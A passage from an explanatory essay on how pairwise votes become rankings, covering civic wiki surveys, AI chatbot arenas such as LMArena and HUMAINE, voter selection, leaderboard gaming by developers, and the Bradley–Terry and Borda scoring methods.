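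The remedy also requires someone to choose a measure of similarity, and Halpern and colleagues point out that the guarantee holds only for that measure. A moderator or a program that compares meanings might treat "protect the watershed" and "ban fracking in the watershed" as near-copies, even though they are different proposals to someone whose main objection is to fracking.

### When companies supply the options

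A company that wants a high rank in an arena has an obvious reason to enter several versions of its model, and a second version may need only a small change in training. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some companies had tested many versions on Chatbot Arena before release and published only the score of the version they chose. Between January and March 2025, the researchers counted 27 private versions from Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models, and ten from Google. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes in the same ranking.

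Private testing can raise a company's published score in two ways. If a company enters ten identical copies, some will get more favorable votes by chance, and the highest of the ten scores will probably be too high. If the versions really differ, testing also helps the company find the one that voters like most.

Singh and colleagues tested identical copies and different versions of models on the live site. Two identical copies of a Cohere model scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Both gaps are small, since on Arena's scale a 17-point lead means winning about 52 per cent of contests and a 38-point lead about 55 per cent.

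LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes how much this matters. The identical copies had margins of error of about plus or minus 20 points, so their scores were consistent with equal quality. LMArena estimated from its own simulation that, with 3,000 votes counted, luck would add about 11 points for a company that tested 50 versions. The advantage disappears as new votes come in.

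Singh and colleagues had simulated much larger gains, but they inconsistently report about 50 points from 20 versions in one place and about 100 from ten in another. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note from LMArena, objects that this simulation mixes luck with real differences between versions, and that its result depends on the spread of scores the researchers assumed. In LMArena's view, real differences are not a problem because a benchmark is supposed to help companies find their best model.

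LMArena is probably right about luck, at least for models that keep collecting votes after release. The other effect of testing doesn't fade, because a version that voters really prefer will keep winning. Whether it is a better model depends on why they prefer it. Answers with headings, lists and bold type win more often in LMArena's votes, so a company that picks the most popular of 27 versions may partly be picking the one with the most appealing layout.

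Singh and colleagues also believed that only certain companies knew they could test several versions. LMArena replied that any developer could do so if the site had capacity, and that it had helped Cohere test nine models that year. It promised that if more than ten versions had been in testing at once, it would label a model's score "provisional" until the model had 2,000 new votes.

Luck can also help a company that publishes every copy, because people mostly notice its best result. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) took Arena's ratings from 1 January 2026 as each model's true quality and simulated new votes. Adding a single copy moved some models up by seven places or more. Small changes in score can move a model that far because the leading models are closely matched. The top model beat the one in twentieth place only 58 per cent of the time.

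The simulated votes all came from one set of true ratings, so this advantage would disappear with enough votes. More votes would not remove C's advantage from its near-copy, because all 100 voters in that example had already voted on every pair.

Hays and colleagues propose that each company rank its own models before the scores are known. No model could then score higher than any model its company had ranked above it. Cohere, for example, would have had to put one of its identical copies first. If it had chosen the copy that scored 1,052, the site would have lowered the other copy's score from 1,069 to 1,052. A company can't know which copy will score higher, so entering a second one would give it almost no advantage on average. As long as the public scores used only new votes, private testing would be harmless under this system and could help companies rank their models correctly.

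A new model can also change the order of other companies' models, as C did for A and B. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Leaderboard Hacking*, using a public set of about 100,000 LMArena votes on 55 models. Models added to change the ranking could move another model up by as many as 15 places, though one to seven was more typical.

The choice of models can change a ranking even when nobody is trying to manipulate it. When Fleisig and colleagues recomputed the ranking without one family of models, such as all the Claude models, the remaining models moved by up to four places relative to one another. Leaving out the same number of votes at random accounted for only part of this movement. Arena's main text ranking rests on millions of votes, so it should be much harder to shift deliberately. Its rankings for specialised tasks such as coding and search have far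 fewer votes and are more vulnerable to manipulation.

Models also leave the pool. Singh and colleagues found that by April 2025, 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in comparisons, although the site officially listed only 47 as retired. LMArena has said it will mark retired models clearly. These removals affect how to read the ranking, because an old model's score may depend on comparisons with models that newer ones were never compared with.

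### Answers that never reach the voters

An arena can have hundreds of models and still offer voters little choice between values. For example, after telling a chatbot about a death in the family, one person might want a reply that draws on their faith, and another might want a secular one. Votes can reveal this difference only if both kinds of reply appear.

In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) tested how much variety AI models provide. They surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person chose one of four answers to each of 20 everyday requests to a chatbot. For each request, the researchers selected three of the answers to cover one of four known differences in values. Their analysis concentrates on two of these differences. One is between traditional or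 religious values and secular ones. The other is between an emphasis on economic and physical security, which they call survival values, and an emphasis on individual self-expression.

People in every country varied widely, and most were somewhere in the middle. The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 AI models and had GPT-4o classify the answers. In English, nearly all the models leaned towards secular and self-expressive answers, and only 41 per cent of the participants had preferences within the range the models covered.

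The 41 per cent figure may exaggerate the gap. The researchers estimated each participant's position on each difference from only about seven choices, so chance accounts for some of the variation between people. Chance affects the models' results less, because the researchers averaged each model's answers over many more requests. They also ran a more direct test that avoids this problem, drawing four answers from the same model, as developers often do when collecting votes. On average, only 15 per cent of these sets included a traditional answer, and 30 per cent included one that emphasised security. When a set lacked the kind of answer a voter wanted, the voter had to choose something else.

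The models can write these answers but rarely do so unless asked, whereas in the AI risk survey moderators removed answers. Zhang and colleagues told a model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values", without naming any values. The share of sets with a traditional answer rose to 60 per cent, and the share with one that emphasised security to 53 per cent. In later tests, sets that a single model wrote this way were better for teaching AI models these preferences than answers collected separately from 21 models.

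The researchers used this method to build the Community Alignment dataset, which contains more than 233,000 comparisons. About four in ten sets still had no traditional answer, so the method doesn't guarantee that every important view appears. The researchers checked for only two broad differences in values and acknowledge that people's values differ in other ways.

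## Deciding who votes and how much each voter counts

Even if the pool contains every important view, the ranking may reflect only part of the public, because some people never vote and others vote hundreds of times. Organisers decide whom to invite, invitees decide whether to take part and when to stop, and the scoring method determines how much each voter counts.

### Who is invited and who turns up

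Salganik and Levy describe the pairwise wiki survey as a new way of interacting with respondents, "not a new way of sampling". An organiser could draw a random sample of residents from city records, or pay for a representative online panel, and have those people vote on the same pairs. Practical difficulties kept New York and the OECD from using random samples, so their results describe only the people who responded. New York's Mayor's Office publicised its survey on social media and at meetings in all five boroughs, and probably reached mostly residents already interested in city planning. The Collective Intelligence Project recruited a sample of Americans that matched the population for its survey on AI risk.

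Limiting who can vote is sometimes the right choice. *SciArena* (2025) describes an arena for questions about scientific literature, where most people can't judge the answers. It began with 102 researchers, who cast 20,832 votes, or about 204 each. The organisers then opened it to everyone, but they count only votes from users who accept the terms of use and pass a check for unusual voting behaviour.

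Compar:IA, the French government's arena, invites the general public to vote, without an account or payment. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026), in *compar:IA*, report that it had attracted more than 300,000 visitors and 250,000 votes by February 2026. Schools and universities use it widely, and a national platform for digital skills has added it to a course that more than 1.5 million students are expected to take in 2026. If one in six of those students voted once, they would cast as many votes as the site collected in its first 16 months. The ranking could then largely reflect students' preferences, even if the voting rules stayed the same. Termignon and colleagues advise readers to treat positions in the ranking as indicative, partly because users select themselves.

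### When a few people cast most of the votes

New York's 1,436 respondents gave an average of 22 responses each, but the number varied widely from person to person. If Salganik and Levy had treated the survey like a ten-question questionnaire, keeping only each person's first ten responses and dropping anyone who gave fewer, they would have lost about 75 per cent of the responses in New York and about the same share in the OECD's survey.

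Counting every vote avoids this loss but makes influence unequal. All Our Ideas shows voters a simple score that is close to the percentage of contests an option has won. Someone who votes 100 times has 100 times as much influence on that score as someone who votes once.

Even counting the voters is difficult. All Our Ideas counts sessions, which end after ten minutes of inactivity, so a person who returns later is counted as a second respondent. A software fault also started a new session after every vote for some people. In the New York data, this fault made 52 sessions look like 710 until Salganik and Levy corrected the records.

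Arena votes are also concentrated. In the Chatbot Arena records that Chen and colleagues studied, the most active 1 per cent of voters cast 22 per cent of the votes on unchanged models. The records identify voters by network address, so a whole classroom may appear as one voter and a commuter as several. *3D Arena* (2025), which describes an arena for computer-generated 3D objects, reports a median of 8 votes per user and no sign that a few "super voters" dominate. But 3.7 per cent of its users cast more than 50 votes each, so together they cast at least 12 per cent of the total.

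Unequal voting matters mainly if frequent and occasional voters have different opinions. Chen and colleagues found that, within the same month, votes from people who had already voted at least ten times were 2.56 percentage points more likely to be "both are bad" than votes from people with less experience.

### Vegans and bicycles

Salganik and Levy use an imaginary case to show how frequent voters can distort a score. In it, all vegans love bicycles, everyone else hates them, and vegans vote more often. The numbers below are invented to show the size of the effect. They assume a pool of 200 options, including "more bike racks in Manhattan". If the site draws pairs evenly, that option appears in one pair in 100.

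| | Vegans | Non-vegans |
|---|---|---|
| People | 200 | 800 |
| Votes per person | 100 | 5 |
| Total votes | 20,000 | 4,000 |
| People who see the bike racks at least once | 127 | 39 |
| Chance of choosing them over another option | 90% | 20% |

If every person counted equally, the bike racks would have an average win rate of 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 20 = 34. Because the simple score counts every vote equally and vegans cast five votes in six, it is about 78, which makes an unpopular proposal look like one of the favourites.

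Salganik and Levy average their model's estimates of each voter's opinions, so each person counts once. This doesn't solve the problem, because 834 of the 1,000 voters never saw the bike racks. The model has to estimate their opinions from the 166 people who did, 127 of whom are vegans. If it gave everyone else the average opinion of these 166, the score would be about 74. The real model estimates opinions on a different scale, so its exact result would differ, but the bias would be in the same direction.

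In the New York and OECD surveys, the simple scores and the model's scores correlated at about 0.95. This agreement doesn't guarantee that either set of scores is accurate, since in the example the two methods also nearly agree and both give scores about 40 points too high.

The same guesswork applies to people who voted before an option was added. If a resident proposed the bike racks in January, the model would infer what October's voters think of them from the votes of people who came later. That works only if the later voters are similar to the earlier ones, which they may not be if a cycling club has just shared the link.

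An organiser can correct the score in several ways:

- **Capping votes.** If only each person's first five votes count, the expected score returns to 34. But the cap discards 19,000 of the 24,000 votes.
- **Weighting votes.** Dividing each vote by the number its voter cast also gives 34 on average and keeps every vote. However, only about 40 votes on the bike racks come from non-vegans, and these now carry 80 per cent of the weight. The score is about as uncertain as one based on 62 equally weighted votes.
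- **Asking about the voters.** If voters say whether they are vegan, the organiser can estimate the two groups' opinions separately and combine them according to the groups' sizes. Salganik and Levy recommend adding characteristics of this kind to their model.

Only the last method can also correct for who voted. If vegans were 3 per cent of the city's residents but 20 per cent of the voters, the score for the city would be 0.03 × 90 + 0.97 × 20, or about 22. A cap or a weight for frequent voting would leave it at 34. But the organiser has to know which characteristic matters, and few people planning a survey about a greener city would think to ask about diet.

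Princeton released Salganik and Levy's data and code in 2026, so other researchers can test how much caps or weights would change the real rankings.

### Arena voters and their prompts

LMArena describes its community as ranging from AI enthusiasts and students to researchers, developers and everyday users. In *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, the economist El Hadi Caoui (2025) puts more emphasis on specialists, describing users as researchers, engineers and technically engaged early adopters, who may notice small differences between answers that other people would miss. Both descriptions are hard to check because the public voting records do not include voters' ages or occupations.

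Users' locations are easier to establish. Miroyan and colleagues traced the 11,650 users of their arena for web search to 136 countries, with 18.7 per cent in the United States, 9.9 per cent in Russia, 5.9 per cent in Germany and 5.5 per cent in China. Just over half the prompts were in English. This wide spread doesn't make the users typical of the people in any of these countries.

An arena's ranking averages over everything users ask, so common subjects influence it more than rare ones, just as frequent voters influence it more than occasional ones. Caoui sorted English-language prompts from LMArena into the categories an earlier study had used for ChatGPT conversations. Mathematics and coding made up 25 per cent of the arena's prompts in mid-2024 and 17 per cent in mid-2025. On ChatGPT, their share fell from 12 per cent in 2024 to 5 per cent in 2025.

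A difference of this size can reverse a close contest. Suppose one model beats another on 62 per cent of technical prompts but only 48 per cent of the rest. If 17 per cent of the prompts are technical, it wins 50.4 per cent overall, but if only 5 per cent are technical, it wins 48.7 per cent. Caoui's estimates suggest that such trade-offs exist. Models with high scores on coding tests did better on mathematics and coding prompts, but after allowing for their other qualities they did worse in writing and casual conversation.

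To estimate how much ordinary users had gained from better models, Caoui reweighted the prompts to match those on ChatGPT. Any arena could publish a ranking adjusted this way. The adjustment would correct the mix of subjects but not the mix of people, since the votes on poems would still come from the people who ask an arena for poems.

Language appears to affect rankings more than the type of task does. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 89,000 votes from Arena on 52 models in 116 languages, and ranked the models separately for each language family. The top five models in the overall ranking moved by 5 to 14 places on average, and one of them, Grok 4, came last in the Afro-Asiatic family, which includes Arabic and Hebrew. Rankings for a single type of task predicted votes little better than the overall ranking did.

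Some of this movement must be chance. Moondra and colleagues included groups with as few as 50 votes, fewer than the number of models. A ranking fitted to so few votes will match them well even if it would predict new ones poorly. Random groups of votes produced less extreme rankings than language groups did, which suggests that part of the difference is real, but its cause is unclear. A model may lose in Arabic because it writes poor Arabic, even if Arabic speakers want the same things from an answer as everyone else.

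### Comparisons with recruited voters

An organiser who recruits voters can find out who they are. Prolific, a company that finds participants for online research, did this for a ranking called HUMAINE. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) report that 23,404 participants in the United States and Britain compared 28 models. The researchers recruited similar numbers from each of 22 groups defined by age, ethnicity or politics within each country, and paid them £9 an hour. Participants chose a subject, sent at least three messages to two anonymous models at once, and then said which was better overall and on four specific qualities.

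A statistical model gave each AI model a general score, plus an adjustment for each age, ethnic and political group. The researchers weighted these adjustments by each group's share of the population in census data, so a small group did not count for more in the final ranking just because Prolific had recruited many of its members.

Rankings varied most by age. On average, a model's rank within an age group was 2.8 places from its overall rank, compared with 1.5 places for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age, but fifth and tenth respectively among those aged 55 and over. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first in this older group in both countries and first overall, with a 95.6 per cent probability that it was the best model.

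So the sample's age profile could easily change which model comes second or fifth, though in this case probably not which comes first. A shift of two or three places can also reflect a small difference in opinion, because many of the lower-ranked models had nearly equal scores. Small groups also provide few votes per pair of models. In the HUMAINE votes that *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) uses, the smallest of four ethnic groups cast 1,392 votes on 15 models, or about 13 per possible pair.

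Recruitment and census weights don't completely remove self-selection. Someone over 55 who signs up for paid online studies may differ from a neighbour who has never used a chatbot, but the weighting uses the first to represent the second. Petrova and colleagues also did not adjust for gender, education or income.

Comparing HUMAINE's ranking with Arena's would not isolate the effect of the voters either, because the two groups ask about different things. Only 2.4 per cent of HUMAINE conversations were requests for technical help, while 71.5 per cent were searches for information. Health was the most common subject, followed by sport. Researchers could separate the effect of the voters from that of the prompts by showing recruited voters a sample of Arena's prompts and answers and checking whether they choose differently from Arena's voters.

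The result most relevant to values is that participants called a tie on "trust, ethics and safety", one of the four specific qualities, 65 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for the overall choice. The models may have been equally trustworthy, but Petrova and colleagues think that everyday conversations often give people too little evidence to judge this quality. If so, recruiting a more representative group would not help unless its members also discussed topics that tested a model's ethics. The researchers propose future comparisons on sensitive subjects and ethical dilemmas.

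Other companies have also started collecting details about voters. In September 2025 Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, launched a ranking called SEAL Showdown that records each voter's verified age, country, education, profession and language. According to Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025), the voters are unpaid volunteers from Scale's pool of contributors, who get free access to expensive models. Readers can look up the ranking for their own age group or profession, but the voters are still people who chose to work with an AI data company.

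### Protection against dishonest votes

Some people try to gain influence by voting dishonestly. Random pairing slows them down because they have to wait for a particular idea to appear, but Salganik and Levy caught one voter shortening the wait by clicking "I can't decide" to skip pairs. With New York's final pool of 269 options, someone who skipped a pair every two seconds would reach a given idea in under five minutes on average.

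Two of the site's rules removed 2,027 votes in New York, about 7 per cent of the total. One discards votes that follow a skip, and the other counts only the first of several quick clicks on the same pair. Salganik and Levy don't believe large-scale manipulation took place in either survey, but they acknowledge their rules can't prevent every kind of manipulation.

Hiding the models' names also protects arenas, but less than it seems, because a program can learn to recognise models from their answers. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, studied what a dishonest voter could do with such a program. They used a copy of about 1.7 million past votes to avoid interfering with the live site, and had warned its operators in September 2024.

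A voter who acted only when one chosen model appeared would need more than 10,000 votes to raise it by one place. The site had over 190 models, and each appeared in only about 1 per cent of comparisons. But a Bradley–Terry model computes all the scores together, so a vote between two other models can also change the chosen model's rank. When Min and colleagues used this, hundreds of votes were enough to improve a model's rank.

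How much a few votes can change a ranking depends on how close the contest is. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, looked for the smallest changes that would put a different model first. In a set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes, reversing three votes was enough, as was removing five or adding nine. In a set of 29,849 votes on models that interpret images, it took 25 reversals or 50 removals.

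These are worst cases because the researchers could search the complete records for the most influential votes. Changing randomly chosen votes hardly affected the ranking. Oyarhoseini and colleagues also tried a stricter test, which counted one model as overtaking another only if their margins of error no longer overlapped. Passing this test took 13 times as many changes on average. An arena that reports close models as tied therefore gives manipulators less to gain and avoids presenting a genuine near-tie as a victory.

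Existing defences include limiting daily votes from one network address, searching for unusual voting patterns, and discarding votes where an answer reveals the model's name. Min and colleagues tested several defences and concluded that arenas need stronger ones. *RSI Arena* counted a vote only if the voter had had time to read both answers, and rejected all votes from browsers that often failed this test. It also mixed in comparisons where one answer was off-topic. Voters chose the on-topic answer in 100 of 102 of these, yet *RSI Arena* rejected 394 of 1,685 ordinary votes (23 per cent). Either many people who could spot an irrelevant answer were voting without reading closely, or the checks excluded many fast readers.

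Stronger checks can also change who votes. All Our Ideas and compar:IA let people vote without logging in because a login would discourage some of them, probably some groups more than others. A strict daily limit per network address would most affect people who share a connection, such as a class of French students trying compar:IA at school.

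## Turning the votes into a ranking

When voting closes, the organiser has a list of votes, each recording that somebody preferred one idea to another. New York's list held 26,604 valid votes. Several formulas can turn such a list into a ranking, and they don't always put the same idea first.

### Counting wins and losses

Salganik and Levy give the formula for the simple score on the All Our Ideas website as

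100 × (*w* + 1) / (*w* + *l* + 2),

where *w* is the number of contests the option has won and *l* the number it has lost. The formula adds one imaginary win and one imaginary loss to every record. An option with no votes therefore starts at 50, and an option that has won its only contest gets 67 instead of 100. The imaginary votes soon stop mattering. With 300 wins and 100 losses, the score is 74.9 and the plain percentage is 75.

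The site can update this score after every vote, but the formula leaves out the strength of an option's opponents. An idea that wins 30 of its 40 contests scores 74 whether it was paired with the most popular ideas in the pool or the least popular. In New York, the 25 seed options could only be paired with one another at the start, and they were stronger on average than the ideas residents added later. Some of their losses were therefore to strong opponents, but the formula counted these the same as losses to weak ones. The distortion was probably small, since these scores agreed closely with those from Salganik and Levy's full model.

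### Scores that take opponents into account

Statistical models deal with opponents by estimating all the scores together. In the Bradley–Terry model, each option *i* has a score *sᵢ*, and its chance of beating option *j* is

1 / (1 + e^(−(*sᵢ* − *sⱼ*))).

Two options with equal scores each have a 50 per cent chance of winning, and an option that leads by 1 has a 73 per cent chance. The model is simpler if we define an option's strength as e raised to the power of its score. An option's chance of winning is then its strength divided by the sum of the two strengths, so an option with strength 3 has a 75 per cent chance of beating one with strength 1.

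Thurstone's bell curve gives a similar model, the Thurstone–Mosteller model, in which all options have the same scatter. The chance that option *i* beats option *j* is Φ(*sᵢ* − *sⱼ*), where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. An option that scores 1 higher than another has an 84 per cent chance of winning. Salganik and Levy report that the two models give essentially equivalent results in practice, and chose the bell curve because it made their computations easier.

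Only differences between scores matter in either model, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing. Statisticians usually set one option's score to zero or make the scores add up to zero. Arena stretches and shifts its scores so that a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1.

To find the scores, a computer searches for the values that make the actual votes most probable. If one option has beaten another three times and lost once, and its chance of winning is *p*, the probability of that record is proportional to *p*³(1 − *p*). This is highest when *p* is 0.75, which corresponds to a lead of log 3, or about 1.1. With many options, the computer multiplies the probabilities of all the votes. In practice it adds their logarithms, because the same scores maximise both:

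log-likelihood = sum over all votes of log P(winner beats loser).

Opponents matter in this calculation because surprising results change the scores more. A win that had a 10 per cent chance under the current scores raises the winner's score nine times as much as a win that had a 90 per cent chance.

New York's 269 options form 36,046 pairs, each of which could have its own chance of either result, but a Bradley–Terry model describes them all with 268 free numbers. It can therefore predict the result for two ideas that no voter saw together. However, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) explain in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, the model can describe only groups whose choices fit consistent scores on a single scale.

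Sometimes no finite scores fit the votes best. For example, if an option has won every contest, raising its score always makes the votes more probable. Fang and colleagues give the exact condition, which Lester Ford proved in 1957. Finite best-fitting scores exist exactly when, for every way of dividing the options into two groups, at least one option in each group has beaten an option in the other. A small set of votes may not meet this condition. The usual remedy is to add a small penalty for extreme scores, which has much the same effect as All Our Ideas' imaginary win and loss.

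### A table with a row for every voter

The Bradley–Terry model gives each option one score for everybody. Salganik and Levy wanted to allow for disagreement, so they set out to estimate a table with a row for each voter and a column for each option. Each entry is the value that one voter places on one option, and the chance that voter *j* chooses option *a* over option *b* is

Φ(*θ*(*j*,*a*) − *θ*(*j*,*b*)),

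where *θ*(*j*,*a*) is the entry in row *j* and column *a*. New York's table had 1,397 rows and 269 columns, or about 376,000 entries. That is 14 entries for every vote, and about nine in ten of them concern an option that the voter never saw.

To fill the gaps, the model assumes that voters' opinions of an idea form a bell curve around its average value, with the same spread for every idea. If a voter has never seen an idea, the model draws that voter's opinion of it from the idea's bell curve. It doesn't use what the voter thinks of similar ideas, so it draws opinions of bike racks from the same curve for voters who always support bike lanes and voters who always oppose them.

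The bell curve also poorly describes opinion on an idea that half the voters love and half detest, because it puts most people in the middle. Salganik and Levy suspect that their assumption about how opinions are distributed is the most likely source of problems. They repeated the analysis with the spread halved and doubled and got essentially the same results, but this doesn't test whether the curve has the right shape.

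Once the table is complete, the average win rate follows from it:

score of *i* = 100 × average of Φ(*θ*(*j*,*i*) − *θ*(*j*,*k*)) over every voter *j* and every other option *k*.

Suppose one voter values bike racks at 2, street trees at 1 and buses at 0, while another values them at 0, 0 and 1. The first voter would choose bike racks over trees 84 per cent of the time and over buses 98 per cent of the time. The second would choose bike racks over trees 50 per cent of the time and over buses 16 per cent of the time. The bike racks' score is 62, the average of these four percentages.

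The computation took about 36 hours for each survey, which is why the website uses the simpler formula. Salganik and Levy separated the table from the final score so that other researchers could summarise it differently. For example, an organiser could use the table, but not a list of scores, to count how many voters value each option above each other one, and so look for a majority winner. Ranking by average win rate is one way to treat disagreement, and the organiser chooses it after estimating what people think.

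### Fitting one score per option to a divided public

A Bradley–Terry model leaves less room for this choice because it has no separate rows for voters who disagree. It treats the votes as if they came from one typical person who sometimes wavers. When the voters have different rankings and every pair comes up equally often, the model ranks the options by average win rate.

The Borda count gives the same order. Under this voting rule, each voter gives an option one point for every option they rank below it. In the example with 100 voters, 55 rank refusing harmful requests (A) first, truth (B) second and simplicity (C) third, and the other 45 rank them B, C, A. A gets 110 points, B gets 145 and C gets 45. Dividing each total by two, the number of opponents each option faces, gives the average win rates of 55, 72.5 and 22.5 percent.

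The proof is short. Let *pᵢⱼ* be the share of voters who prefer option *i* to option *j*, and *qᵢⱼ* the share that the Bradley–Terry model predicts. With a very large number of votes spread evenly over the pairs, the log-likelihood is proportional to the sum over all pairs of

*pᵢⱼ* log *qᵢⱼ* + *pⱼᵢ* log *qⱼᵢ*.

At the best-fitting scores, a tiny change in *sᵢ* makes no difference to this sum, so its derivative is zero. The derivative of log *qᵢⱼ* is 1 − *qᵢⱼ*, and that of log *qⱼᵢ* is −*qᵢⱼ*. Since *pᵢⱼ* and *pⱼᵢ* add up to 1, each pair contributes

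*pᵢⱼ*(1 − *qᵢⱼ*) − *pⱼᵢqᵢⱼ* = *pᵢⱼ* − *qᵢⱼ*.

These contributions must cancel out for every option, so

sum of *pᵢⱼ* over all opponents *j* = sum of *qᵢⱼ* over all opponents *j*.

The model therefore reproduces each option's average win rate exactly, even if it is wrong about every pair. Ranking the options by score also gives the same order as ranking them by average win rate. Adding ½ to both sides, as if each option had also tied with itself, makes the right-hand side the sum of 1 / (1 + e^(−(*sᵢ* − *sⱼ*))) over all the options, including *i*. This sum is the same function of *sᵢ* for every option, and it rises as *sᵢ* rises, so an option with a higher score must have a higher average win rate, and vice versa.

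Mathematicians found this result several times. According to Halpern and colleagues, the equation between the two sums appears in a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it independently in 1952, as did Ford in 1957, and two later authors restated it. All of them assumed that the chances of winning follow the model. In 2009 Anderson and colleagues stated the result in nearly its present form.

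*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) examines the reward models that AI developers train on people's votes. It shows that a standard reward model with enough data and flexibility combines conflicting votes by Borda count, whether or not its developers intended this. The result applies when votes depend on hidden context, meaning anything that affects a vote but isn't included in the data the model receives. Examples include the voter's identity and the instruction the voter was given, since some datasets mix votes on helpfulness with votes on harmlessness.

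With C's score fixed at zero, the best-fitting scores for the 100 voters are about 0.99 for A and 1.52 for B. The scores are finite even though C never beats B, because C beats A in 45 votes, A beats B and B beats C, which satisfies Ford's condition. If the 45 voters had ranked the principles B, A, C instead, C would have lost every vote and its score would have fallen without limit relative to the others.

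| Contest | Voters who prefer the first option | Bradley–Terry prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 55% | 37% |
| A against C | 55% | 73% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

Each prediction is wrong by 18 percentage points, but the errors average out over each option's two contests. On Arena's scale, B (truth) would lead A by about 92 points. That lead implies that B would win a direct vote by 63 to 37, but B actually loses by 45 to 55.

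No set of Bradley–Terry scores could fit these voters well. A beats B, and a model that matches that result must predict a bigger win for A over C than for B over C. But every voter prefers B to C, while A beats C by only 55 to 45. The model can score A above B only by making worse errors in its other predictions.

Margins of error don't reveal this problem. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) calculates them with a method that remains valid when the Bradley–Terry model is false, but they then describe uncertainty about the best-fitting scores, and they shrink as votes come in. With ten million votes from the same mix of people, the margin around B's score of 1.52 would be tiny, but the prediction for A against B would still be 37 per cent. Arena now shows a range of plausible ranks alongside each model's rank, which helps readers recognise close contests but has the same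 limitation.

### Broad acceptance or majority support

Whether B or A should come first is a question of fairness as much as statistics. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring breadth of acceptance. It tends to rank compromises that do fairly well with everyone above options that divide people. In the example, nobody ranks truth below second place, while 45 people rank refusing harmful requests last. If all 100 people have to live with the same AI model, there is a good argument for ranking first the principle that nobody puts last. A rule based only on majorities would let 55 people override the other 45 every time the same two groups disagreed.

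In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) argue that an AI model should give the answer most people prefer, and that an option hardly anyone wants shouldn't affect the result. In their example, five people choose a colour, and their rankings follow the same pattern as those of the 100 voters. Red wins the Borda count with 7 points to blue's 6, although three of the five like blue best.

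The choice also affects how easily voters can manipulate the ranking. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the Borda count gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. If 36 of the 55 voters who favour A falsely claimed to prefer C to B, B's average win rate would drop from 72.5 to 54.5, just below A's 55. They could do this without choosing their pairs, by voting for C whenever it came up against B. These votes wouldn't affect a direct count of A against B.

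Another objection to the Borda count is that last place doesn't mean strong dislike, since pairwise votes show only which option a voter prefers, not by how much. The 45 voters might think refusing harmful requests is nearly as important as explaining things simply. A majority count ignores strength of feeling too, so 55 people with a slight preference outvote 45 who care a great deal.

Both rules can be useful, but they support different claims. To report that most people put one principle ahead of another, an organiser needs the direct result for those two principles. A high average win rate shows only that a principle does well against the rest of this pool. It is probably the more useful measure for a city shortlisting 20 ideas, since the list should contain ideas that appeal to many people. It is less suitable when two principles conflict and the organiser wants to know which one the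 public would put first.

### Why it matters which pairs people see

The proof assumed that every pair comes up equally often. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, show what happens in general. If the true share of votes in a pair is *p* and the model predicts *q*, one measure of the error is

*p* log(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) log((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)),

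which is zero when the prediction is exactly right and grows as the two shares move apart. Statisticians call it the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Pukdee and colleagues prove that fitting a Bradley–Terry model means making the average of these errors as small as possible, with each pair weighted by how often people compared it.

If some set of scores predicts every pair correctly, the weights make no difference in the long run. If no such scores exist, some predictions must be wrong, and the errors are larger for pairs that few people saw. The organiser's rule for choosing pairs therefore affects the ranking, however many votes come in.

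In the example with 100 voters, the errors under even sampling are about 0.07 for A against B, 0.07 for A against C, and 0.20 for B against C. If the site instead devotes 80 per cent of its votes to A against B and 10 per cent to each of the other pairs, an error on A against B counts eight times as much as the same error on another pair. The best fit for A against B therefore moves closer to the true 55 per cent.

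| | Each pair gets a third of the votes | A against B gets 80% of the votes |
|---|---|---|
| Score of A | 0.99 | 1.28 |
| Score of B | 1.52 | 1.20 |
| Score of C | 0 | 0 |
| Predicted share for A against B | 37% | 52% |

A now leads, though nobody has changed their mind. A overtakes B once the site shows A against B more than 4.5 times as often as each of the other pairs. The simple winning percentage is just as sensitive to how often each pair is shown. With these votes, A has won 55 per cent of its contests and B only 51 per cent, because B has had fewer easy wins over C.

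All Our Ideas tries to spread votes evenly across pairs. Its catch-up rule makes the chance of showing a pair proportional to 1/(*n* + 1), where *n* is the number of votes the pair already has, regardless of which ideas are winning. The site also limits any single pair to about 5 per cent of the draws so that voters don't keep seeing the same one. The catch-up rule helps ideas that were added late and moves the results towards those of even sampling.

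Chatbot Arena, as Chiang and colleagues described it in 2024, chose pairs to reduce uncertainty as quickly as possible. For each pair, the site estimated how much one more vote would narrow the margin of error, and it sampled the pair in proportion to this gain:

√(*v*/*n*) − √(*v*/(*n* + 1)),

where *n* is again the number of votes so far and *v* measures how much the results vary. If *v* is the same for both, a pair with 100 votes is about 31 times as likely to appear as one with 1,000. Under All Our Ideas' rule it would be about ten times as likely. Chatbot Arena also concentrated votes on models that performed similarly, because their order was harder to settle. This saves votes, but it can produce the kind of uneven sampling that put A ahead of B.

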